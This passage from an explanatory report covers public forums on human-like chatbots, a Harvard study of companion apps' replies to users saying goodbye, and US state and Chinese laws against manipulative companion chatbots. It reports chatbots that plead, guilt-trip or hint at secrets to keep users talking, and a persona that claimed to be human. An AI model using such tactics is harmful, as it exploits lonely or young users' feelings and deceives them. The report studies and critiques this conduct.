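The strongest pattern is that people's support for a human-like chatbot depends on whether users know it is a chatbot. After deliberation, majorities in all four countries supported human-like chatbots when users know this, and between 64% and 79% opposed them when users don't. Requiring that users know would rule out a chatbot that insists it is a real woman, as "Big sis Billie" did.

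Telling users that the chatbot is an AI would do much less in the farewell case, because the lonely adult already knows. In every country, the most popular option among participants was to inform users once, when they first register. A chatbot that did so could then be as human-like as its makers wanted and still meet the condition.

Deliberation changed minds less than it may appear from the table. Many of the shifts are small, and for human-like chatbots with informed users, only Spain's rise in average rating was statistically significant. Some of the extra support came from people who had been undecided. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by more than 11 percentage points, but opposition stayed at about 50%, while the share of people who didn't know or were in the middle fell.

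Support in the United States also differed widely by age, which the national figures don't show. Before the discussions, support for proposals on romantic relationships, any legal use, and using chatbots to help with human relationships was 20 to 40 percentage points higher among Americans aged 44 and under than among older ones. The gap narrowed slightly afterwards.

### Later forums and the Global Dialogues

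Meta and the Stanford lab held another forum in October 2024, this time on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as talk. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants favored human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues, and wanted transparency and control across all the topics. Meta's summary mentions the support for agents that remember past conversations and adapt to local culture, but omits the finding about human-like agents.

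In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum with 503 people from the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, though more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary reports anything on companionship, but the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, so this doesn't show that participants were unconcerned about chatbots that exploit their feelings. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

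The Collective Intelligence Project has asked about companionship more directly in its Global Dialogues, a series of surveys in which people also explain their answers and respond to other people's answers. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* includes seven rounds in its 2025 index, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The fourth round was about relationships between humans and AI. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38% of the round's 1,052 participants believed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

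Agnew, the project's research director, writes that nearly one in five people find it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, and that more than one in ten would consider it themselves if AI became advanced enough. She finds the public surprisingly open to digital intimacy, but by her figures about four in five people didn't call such a relationship acceptable.

The Collective Intelligence Project argues that communities have fundamentally different values about relationships and boundaries, and that only collective methods can address these differences. Results from Meta's forum give mixed support to the claim about values. Brazilians were much more favourable than Germans towards conversational tactics, but support for informed romance after deliberation was between 37% and 38% in all four countries.

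### How the question shapes the answer

Two proposals in Meta's forum show how much wording can affect support. One would let informed users do anything they like with a chatbot, "including romantic relationships". The other would let users, informed or not, do anything they desire within legal bounds. Romance with a chatbot is legal for adults, so the second proposal seems to permit everything the first does, without the safeguard. Yet it was more popular in every country. In Brazil, 64% supported it, compared with 38% for the first.

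Participants were presumably reacting to the example, since "romantic relationships" suggests a specific situation and "within legal bounds" sounds like a general freedom. Wording may also partly explain Agnew's lower figure of one in five, because someone can disapprove of a romance with a chatbot and still think adults should be free to have one. Another reason may be that her participants came from many more countries.

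The proposal on conversational tactics is the closest any of these forums came to asking about manipulation. Getting people to reveal their deepest thoughts can help them or take advantage of them, and researchers had warned before the Sparrow project that chatbots might exploit trust to obtain private information. The proposal's stated purpose is to offer "the greatest potential support", and it requires that the user know. The conversation could look the same if the chatbot used the tactics to keep people talking for longer, but a proposal with that stated purpose would probably have been much less popular.

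Participants in the 2023 constitution experiment were free to raise manipulation themselves, but the instructions described a chatbot that gives information, writes code and essays, and helps with research. People asked to write rules for such a tool will naturally think of accuracy and bias. Participants might have written quite different rules if the instructions had described a companion chatbot for lonely people.

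The selection method also favored broad statements, because a statement had to appeal to both opinion groups. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, but a narrower statement, such as one forbidding a chatbot to ask users to stay, gives people more to disagree with. Participants also tended to describe behavior they wanted. More than half of the public principles encourage something, whereas a rule against manipulation prohibits something. The same person can object to manipulation and want a chatbot that seems to care, but only the second wish is easy to write as a friendly one-line request.

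Ranking exercises limit people further. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, wrote a charter of eleven principles and then asked survey respondents to rank them from most to least important for a chatbot (*Apertus*, 2025). This can show which principles people would put first, but it can't show that one is missing. One principle also has to come last, even if people care a good deal about all eleven.

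STELA, a study that Bergman and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2024, elicited rules from communities, whereas DeepMind had drafted Sparrow's rules itself. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes STELA's method as deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States. In a national sample, such a community might have too few members to form an opinion group, and its concerns could be lost when researchers select the popular statements. In a focus group, its members can also explain what they mean by a word like "respect", but a few small groups can't show how common a view is.

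If a forum took up the farewell case, its answer could depend on how the question was worded. Most participants would probably say no if asked whether a chatbot should be allowed to use guilt to stop people from leaving, because the word "guilt" already implies that doing so is wrong. But a majority might well say yes if asked whether a companion chatbot should be able to tell informed users that it will miss them, judging by the support for emotional cues. Both questions describe roughly the same message, so a developer could honestly cite either result as what the public wants.

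It would be better to show participants the whole conversation with two possible endings, one where the chatbot pleads with the user to stay and one where it just says goodnight, and ask which they would want. The forum could ask them to choose once for themselves and once for a lonely relative. Some people might choose the plea for themselves and the goodnight for their mother, and a developer would learn more from that than from the percentage of participants who favor autonomy.

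### Effects on chatbots in use

Huang and colleagues trained their public model for research and don't report that Anthropic released it. However, Anthropic says in its model card for the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, that it added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution as a result of this research. Public input therefore changed a deployed model's rules on accessibility, but not on manipulation.

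Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* makes a broader claim with less detail, saying that the results helped shape some of the company's "most foundational choices" in designing its AI products. On its general page about the forums, Meta promises updates on how it uses them, but the only product change it names there is a tool for muting people in virtual worlds, which came from an earlier forum about the metaverse.

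In October 2023, more than 70% of participants in every country wanted developers to train chatbots to stick to friendly companionship. But the internal Meta standards that Reuters reported on in 2025 allowed the company's chatbots to play romantic roles.

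## Companion chatbots, emotional dependence and new laws

Companion apps sell romance as well as friendship, and their makers have a reason to keep people talking because longer use brings in more money from advertising, subscriptions and extras. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, tested how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. It is the most direct evidence that replies like the one in the farewell case occur in real products. Several states have since passed laws against such replies, almost entirely to protect minors.

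### How six apps answered a goodbye

An app can only respond to a goodbye if the user says one, and most users don't. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two other collections. But longer conversations were more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest did. Users who say goodbye, and so can be urged to stay, are therefore often the ones who have been talking to the chatbot longest.

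The researchers then tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or implying that the chatbot would suffer.

Five of the apps gave manipulative replies, at rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The paper's headline figure, 37.4%, is the average for these five. Flourish, a mental well-being app, gave none, so the share across all 1,200 replies was about 31%. The replies came from real products, but no real person was trying to leave, so the abstract's phrase "real farewells" is only partly accurate.

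Flourish is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one) and, unlike the others, sold no premium features. De Freitas and colleagues take its clean record as evidence that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. This is plausible, but one app is weak evidence. Among the other five, the source of income is a poor predictor of behavior. Chai carried advertising and sold extras, like PolyBuzz and Talkie, yet its chatbots pleaded far less often.

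The characters may explain some of the difference. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and Character.AI advertises millions of characters created by its users. A clingy reply from one of these may come from a description that a user wrote and nobody at the company has read. To prevent such replies, the company would need a rule that overrides the creator's instructions, much as OpenAI's root-level rules override a developer's instructions.

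De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' prompts or unplanned side effects. Any of these could be right. Williams and colleagues had shown that models can learn to manipulate from users' feedback, and xAI wrote jealousy into Ani's instructions.

### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. People could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange in an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how much it made them want to stop using the app.

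| The chatbot's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | none | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing it wants to say | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
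| Protests that they were only just getting to know each other | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them not to leave | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% and wasn't part of the experiments.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, but that is in the number of messages sent, and people who got a plain goodbye sent hardly any. On average, the plea closest to the farewell case kept people for about 26 extra seconds, and the hint that there was one more thing to say kept them for just over 80.

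The hint worked by making people curious. Anger also led people to write more, though not to stay longer. One person told the chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many others were polite. Three quarters of those who wrote again repeated that they were leaving.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects, although El-Sayed and colleagues rank guilt appeals among the riskiest tactics. Guilt might need a relationship to work. Few people feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago, but a lonely adult who has talked to the same character for months could react quite differently. A further experiment found no difference between conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, but it tested only the hint, which relies on curiosity and evidently doesn't need a relationship.

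The ratings in the last column suggest that the market won't solve the problem. People wanted to quit an app whose character begged or grabbed them, but the hint put them off no more than a neutral reply did. A company that watched only its complaints and cancellations would learn to replace begging with hints at secrets, which also work better.

None of this measures emotional dependence. The participants were paid adults who said goodbye because they were instructed to, and the researchers observed them for minutes. To show that pleas cause dependence, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare those whose chatbot pleads with those whose chatbot doesn't. Comparing existing users wouldn't be enough, because lonely people may already use these apps more. Earlier work by De Freitas and others found that AI companions relieve loneliness, so the long-term effect could be harmful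 or beneficial. The new paper leaves the long-term effect and the effect on adolescents to later research.

### What companies changed under pressure

A companion company can make a public promise, add a clause to its terms or change the product. Replika's Google Play listing called it "The AI companion who cares". This is a kind of promise, but users could not hold the company to it when the chatbot begged them to stay.

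Clauses in the terms of service can be just as weak. A minimum age, for example, binds the user, who can lie about it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, which makes Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company claimed to exclude minors but had no effective way of checking ages. Both decisions concerned data protection, so neither required Replika to let users leave without pressing them to stay.

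Changing the product does more, but it can hurt people who are already attached. Users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic role play, according to De Freitas and colleagues. A company that made its characters less clingy might face the same reaction from the users who depend on them most.

Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing at the end of October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 within weeks. The announcement followed a year of growing pressure. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It questioned seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and xAI, but not the makers of Replika, Chai or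 Nomi. Hart (2026) later cited the inquiry to Oregon's legislators in *SB 1546 Staff Measure Summary*. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, shortly before Character.AI's announcement. An outsider can't tell which of these pressures was decisive. In January 2026, the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Like Meta's suspension of its characters for teenagers, this kept minors away from the characters but did not settle how a character should respond when a user says goodbye. Adults could still talk to the characters as before.

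### Notices, crisis protocols and breaks

By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the others take effect in 2027.

All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and then at least every three hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice for every user the company knows to be a minor, but for other users only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027,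 goes furthest. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. That requirement is close to what Thongbue Wongbandue's family wanted after a Meta persona told him it was real.

Suppose the lonely adult lives in New York and starts chatting at eight in the evening. A notice says that they aren't communicating with a human. At half past ten they say goodnight, and the chatbot says it will be sad and asks them to stay. The next notice isn't due until eleven. If the plea keeps them chatting until then, the notice will repeat what they already know, and the company will have complied with the law throughout.

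New York's law on AI companions doesn't ban manipulation, though the state's attorney general, Letitia James, said when discussing it that companies must ensure their products "do not manipulate or harm people" (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). Apart from the notice, the law's main requirement is in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, which makes it unlawful to offer a companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service.

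The other eleven states also require crisis protocols. Washington's covers eating disorders, and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to draw on clinical best practice when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. These duties address the worst outcomes, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companions often responded badly to users in crisis. But a protocol depends on signs of crisis in what the user writes, so an ordinary goodnight wouldn't trigger it.

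Break reminders come a little closer to addressing chatbots that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. California's 2025 law and Oregon's law both require companies to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours. This supports a user who wants to log off, but the reminders run on a timer, so one could appear a minute before the chatbot begs the user to stay.

California has since replaced its rules protecting minors with stricter ones. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that, by default, the law limits a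 child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. It also turns off push notifications and the chatbot's lasting memory of past conversations, though the memory rule has some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings.

A time limit prevents a child from chatting all night, regardless of what the chatbot writes. Turning off memory may matter more for dependence, because it is harder to build a relationship with a character that doesn't remember the user the next day.

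### Bans on the plea itself

Unlike California's 2025 law, Washington's and Oregon's laws also directly forbid some manipulative replies, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out. Washington's law requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. Its examples include excessive praise designed to foster attachment, encouraging a child to keep things from parents, and asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. Another example, which nearly describes the farewell case, is simulating "feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account.

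Oregon's law has a similar clause. When a minor wants to leave, companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from sending unsolicited messages that simulate distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise attempting to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user".

If a fifteen-year-old in Oregon says goodnight and the chatbot replies "I will be sad" and then "please stay", this clause covers both statements. The first simulates distress, and the second, because it follows the first, asks for sympathy. The clause would also cover an appeal to guilt or sympathy that makes no claim to feelings, such as a reminder of how long the chatbot has waited. Sparrow's rule about feelings would not cover such an appeal. However, Oregon's ban doesn't apply if the user is an adult.

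A chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say probably falls outside Oregon's clause, even when the user is a minor, because it arouses curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy. Washington's list might cover it, since it is open-ended and includes statements designed to discourage breaks. Both laws address the replies that users already resent more clearly than the one that kept people chatting longest in the experiment.

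Enforcement is another weakness in Oregon. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the attorney general can't enforce the act. Only someone who has suffered a loss or injury can sue, for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A teenager who stayed up for another twenty minutes may find it hard to show an injury, so the act may be hardest to enforce in a case that it describes well.

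New York passed a much broader ban, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Among other things, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal relationship with the user;
- make emotional appeals or give personal opinions;
- flatter the user;
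- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
- use personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier.

The first two items closely resemble the rules that DeepMind wrote for Sparrow in 2022. The question about a mother's hip breaks none of Google's guidelines for Gemini, but the last item would cover it if the user had mentioned the hip the day before.

The law also covers more products and more people than its title suggests. It applies to nearly any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, including general assistants, with exceptions for narrow business tools. It protects every user unless the company has established that they are an adult, and the user's own word isn't enough to establish that. A lonely adult would therefore be protected too, but only until they verified their age.

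| Law | Takes effect | Rule closest to the farewell case | Whom that rule protects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | Notice every three hours | Everyone | Fines, through the attorney general |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours (since replaced) | Minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Ban on simulated distress or guilt at leaving | Minors | Action under the consumer protection act |
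| Oregon SB 1546 | 2027 | Ban on simulated distress and on arousing guilt or sympathy at leaving | Minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| New York S. 9051-B | January 2027 | Ban on emotional appeals and on claims to human emotions | Anyone not shown to be an adult | Up to $25,000 per violation |

Other states have tried different designs. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues. Like Google's frontier framework, the law is based on what a model can do, but it does not require large-scale harm. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*.

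Colorado requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from giving minors responses that simulate emotional dependence. Under rules that its attorney general proposed in August 2026, the state would consider how well a company had tested and monitored its safeguards and fixed any problems. A company that had simulated a few thousand goodbyes and kept the results could use them as evidence of testing. A new Tennessee act makes it "Unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative", according to the summary in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. If that summary is accurate, the act is unusual in addressing training rather than replies.

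### Vagueness and free speech

Business groups immediately called New York's new law unconstitutionally vague and too broad (Atkins, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*, 2026). Tech:NYC, an industry group, objected that keeping children safe shouldn't mean cutting them off from tools that help them learn (Geo News, *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, similarly asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

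This is a fair objection to parts of the law. A chatbot that tells a girl her essay is excellent might be flattering her or giving an accurate assessment. One that says which of two poems it prefers has arguably given a personal opinion, but the harm is hard to see. The attorney general can clarify some of this through regulations. The objection is much weaker against Oregon's clause, which applies only once a user has shown that they want to leave, and names what the chatbot may not do next.

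The free-speech objection is more fundamental. Chatbots produce words, and American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict words because of their content. No state could ban, for example, a novel in which a character begs the reader not to close the book. The federal government may also make this argument. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

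Defenders of the laws can answer that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case declined to hold, at that early stage, that it was, and because the case settled, no higher court will decide the question there. Defenders can also argue that the laws regulate how a company treats its customers, just as states restrict high-pressure sales tactics even though those consist of words. Washington takes this approach and treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act in trade. The argument seems strongest for a rule about customers leaving, because the company has a commercial interest in the customer staying and the customer has just said that they don't want to.

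Another complaint is that companies will face different rules in different states. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that states are converging on similar frameworks, though details still differ, including how often a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI. Not every AI company opposes these laws; OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law, according to the Los Angeles Times.

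### Adults, and going further than the law

The direct bans protect only minors, but researchers have tested the banned practices only on adults. De Freitas and colleagues' participants were over 40 on average. Legislators may reasonably assume that children are at least as easy to sway, but that doesn't explain why the bans exclude adults.

A rule like Oregon's would let adults keep an affectionate companion and would only stop it from making the app harder to close. The usual explanation, that adults should be free to choose, doesn't account for this.

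Character.AI keeps minors out of open-ended chat altogether, which none of the laws in the table requires. Google also introduced its protections for teenagers on Gemini before most of the state bans take effect. For adults, the law requires little beyond a notice and a crisis protocol, and Flourish is the only one of the six apps that clearly did better when users said goodbye. From January 2027, any company that offers companions to minors in Washington will need a way to catch these pleas. It could turn on the same safeguard for adults with little technical work.

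## Chinese developers and the state's rules

China's national rules on manipulative companion chatbots protect adults as well as minors, while most American bans protect only minors. The Chinese rules, called the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them on 10 April with four other government bodies.

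Several of China's best-known AI developers make products that the Measures could affect. ByteDance runs Doubao, a general assistant, and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with characters. Alibaba runs the assistant Qwen. MiniMax makes two companion apps, Xingye for China and Talkie for users abroad. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, mainly offer general assistants.

These companies also have user agreements, and some publish technical reports on their models. Each of these documents may instruct the model not to manipulate people, prohibit customers from doing so, or leave the subject out. Readers can't tell which from the state's rules. If the Measures cover a service, its provider must follow them regardless of the commitments in its own documents.

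### Companions and tools

According to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of all 32 articles, the Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that have continuing emotional interaction with the public in mainland China. They exclude customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research only where these involve no such interaction.

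*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, treats continuity of interaction as the feature that decides whether the rules apply. In their reading, the rules cover long-term companionship but not a single chat with a customer-service bot.

It is less clear whether the Measures cover general assistants. Suppose a man uses Doubao every evening to do his accounts, and after a few weeks he starts telling it about his divorce. The conversations are now emotional and continue from day to day, so the exclusion for work assistants may no longer apply. ByteDance could still argue that the Measures don't cover Doubao because a plain assistant doesn't imitate anyone's personality. The Measures don't specify how many such conversations there must be, or how warm they must be, before they apply.

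Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out that the draft could be read as covering only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text is narrower, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) finds that it still leaves much of the judgment about coverage to providers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (which runs the assistant Yuanbao) responded in roughly the same way, removing custom characters and leaving their general assistants alone.

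The Measures therefore clearly apply if the lonely adult in the farewell case says goodnight to a character on Maoxiang, but ByteDance may well think they don't apply if Doubao's general assistant gives the same reply. This is a large gap, since Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security. New York's law of October 2026 avoids this gap by covering general assistants too.

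The Measures also probably don't protect people outside China. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says they are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the draft as apparently excluding products aimed at overseas users. Talkie, which often answered goodbyes manipulatively in the Harvard tests of companion apps, is such a product, so an American user who gets a manipulative reply from it would have to rely on American law.

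### Dependence and manipulation

Two of Article 8's prohibitions on providers concern manipulation. One covers catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. The other covers using emotional manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests.

In the terms used for developers' documents, this is an explicit rule against manipulation, though the state addresses it to companies rather than to a model. The rule doesn't define manipulation. シティユーワ法律事務所 translates the term as "psychological manipulation", while the Chinese phrase that 段 and colleagues use means "emotional manipulation".

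It is also unclear how much a regulator would have to prove under the item on dependence. The Japanese translation seems to require that the company flatters the user, that the flattery causes dependence, and that the dependence damages the user's relationships. Just Security treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, so either would be enough. Under the first reading, the item would not cover a widower who depends on a companion chatbot but has no relationships to damage.

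This item treats sycophancy as a cause of dependence, though the two are separate. The reasoning, according to 段 and colleagues, is that a chatbot that is always patient and positive may change what people expect of each other and make them worse at dealing with people who aren't. That is plausible, but they don't cite a study that measures it.

The item on decisions combines process and outcome, much as the EU's ban on manipulative AI does. Unlike the EU, China doesn't require the harm to be significant. If a virtual girlfriend told a user that he would buy her a gift if he really loved her, and he spent money he couldn't spare, the item would probably apply. 段 and colleagues give improper sales and investment advice as examples. The item fits the farewell case less well, because staying up another twenty minutes may be an unreasonable decision but doesn't clearly harm a lawful right.

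Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Providers must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health.

A rule about goals could prevent many bad replies at once. Under such a rule, xAI would find it hard to defend the instructions that made Ani possessive and jealous. But companies seldom write down that they want people to be dependent. They are more likely to set a target for minutes of use and call it a measure of enjoyment. A regulator would need internal messages like those New Mexico obtained from Meta, or have to infer the goal from how the characters behave.

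Neither article forbids a chatbot from claiming feelings. 段 and colleagues stress that the Measures target improper manipulation, and that emotional expression and a human-like image are allowed in themselves. A companion chatbot in China may therefore say "I missed you today", which would have broken Sparrow's rule, as long as the company isn't using the line to make someone dependent.

### Saying goodnight under Article 19

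Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to leave the service. When a user asks to leave through an on-screen control, a voice command, a keyword or a similar method, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction.

If the lonely adult types "exit" and the character replies that it will be sad and asks them to stay, the company has broken this rule. A typed "goodnight" is less certain because the Measures don't list the words that count. It could count as a keyword or a similar way of asking to leave, since people understand it as a way to end a conversation. But a company could argue that the rule is about commands, and that people often keep talking for a while after saying goodnight.

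Article 19 forbids obstructing a user who has asked to leave, whatever emotion the chatbot appeals to. It would therefore cover a chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say, which Oregon's clause on guilt and sympathy probably misses. It would also cover a sudden question about the user's mother. Read very literally, it might even rule out replying "Sleep well", though few people would call that an obstruction.

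For adults, Article 19 comes closer to addressing the farewell case than Google's published guidelines for Gemini, the known passages of Meta's standards or the public Grok prompts, none of which has a rule about how to treat someone who is leaving. Google's unpublished persona guidelines or the code of conduct Microsoft published in September 2026 could contain one. For teenagers, Google's stated protections are arguably better than Article 19, because they aim to keep Gemini from expressing needs at any time, without the teenager having to use a keyword first.

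The rule also doesn't cover what a character says after the user has left and come back. A character could greet the user the next evening with "I waited up for you", which might make them less willing to leave early again. Only the broader articles on dependence and manipulation could apply to such a greeting.

### Reminders, children and older people

Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI. Under Article 18, they must repeat this prominently, for instance in a pop-up window, when they find that someone is becoming too dependent. They must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full translation this reminder applies to everyone, and Just Security reads it the same way, but Latham & Watkins list it among the duties towards dependent users.

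Providers may deliver the two-hour reminder in a pop-up window or in the conversation itself. The second option seems to let the character deliver it, for example by saying, "We've been talking for two hours, my love, don't tire yourself out." That message includes the time, but its affectionate tone might make the user want to stay.

段 and colleagues believe that people are much less likely to become emotionally dependent once they clearly know they are talking to a machine. Users' reactions to the removal of characters in July give some reason to doubt this. According to Just Security, users of the social network Rednote mourned characters modeled on dead relatives and partners, and one had come to see a companion as a lover over two years of daily conversation. These were custom characters, so their users presumably knew they were talking to a machine and became attached anyway, though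 disclosure may still prevent some attachments from forming.

The rules for minors are stricter. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives. This ban removes the relationships in which pleading is most likely, although a virtual friend or classmate could still plead. Providers need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also identify minors and provide a special mode in which guardians can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

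Providers must give older people guidance on healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond to requests for help. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese social-science journal, that the Measures use too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable. They propose adding a person's mental condition, which is sensible. Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a Meta chatbot, was 76, but his apparent dementia probably mattered more than his age. A company might notice confusion in what someone writes, though looking for it means monitoring very private conversations.

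### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments for about a month. The final text is stricter in some places and weaker in others.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction with people | Continuing emotional interaction, with some tools excluded |
| Manipulating decisions | No leading users into unreasonable decisions, for example through "emotional traps" | The decisions must also harm users' lawful rights and interests |
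| Leaving | Companionship services may not obstruct it | No covered service may obstruct it, including by continuing the interaction |
| Two hours of use | A pop-up suggesting a pause | A reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives or others close to them | Guidance and risk notices |
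| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation if the user states a plan | The provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The new condition about lawful rights weakens the ban on manipulation. Under the draft, a regulator could have objected to an emotional trap because it led a user into a foolish decision. Under the final text, the regulator must also show that the decision harmed the user's rights. The ban therefore covers the farewell reply less easily than it would have in the draft, and the final text's rule on leaving covers the reply more easily than the ban does.

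The change to the rules on older people is hard to judge. The draft would have stopped a company from giving a widow a chatbot that talks like her son. The final text has no such ban and encourages companionship for older people. The widow might find comfort in the imitation, especially if her son seldom calls. But she might also agree to anything it asked, and a company could use that to sell her things.

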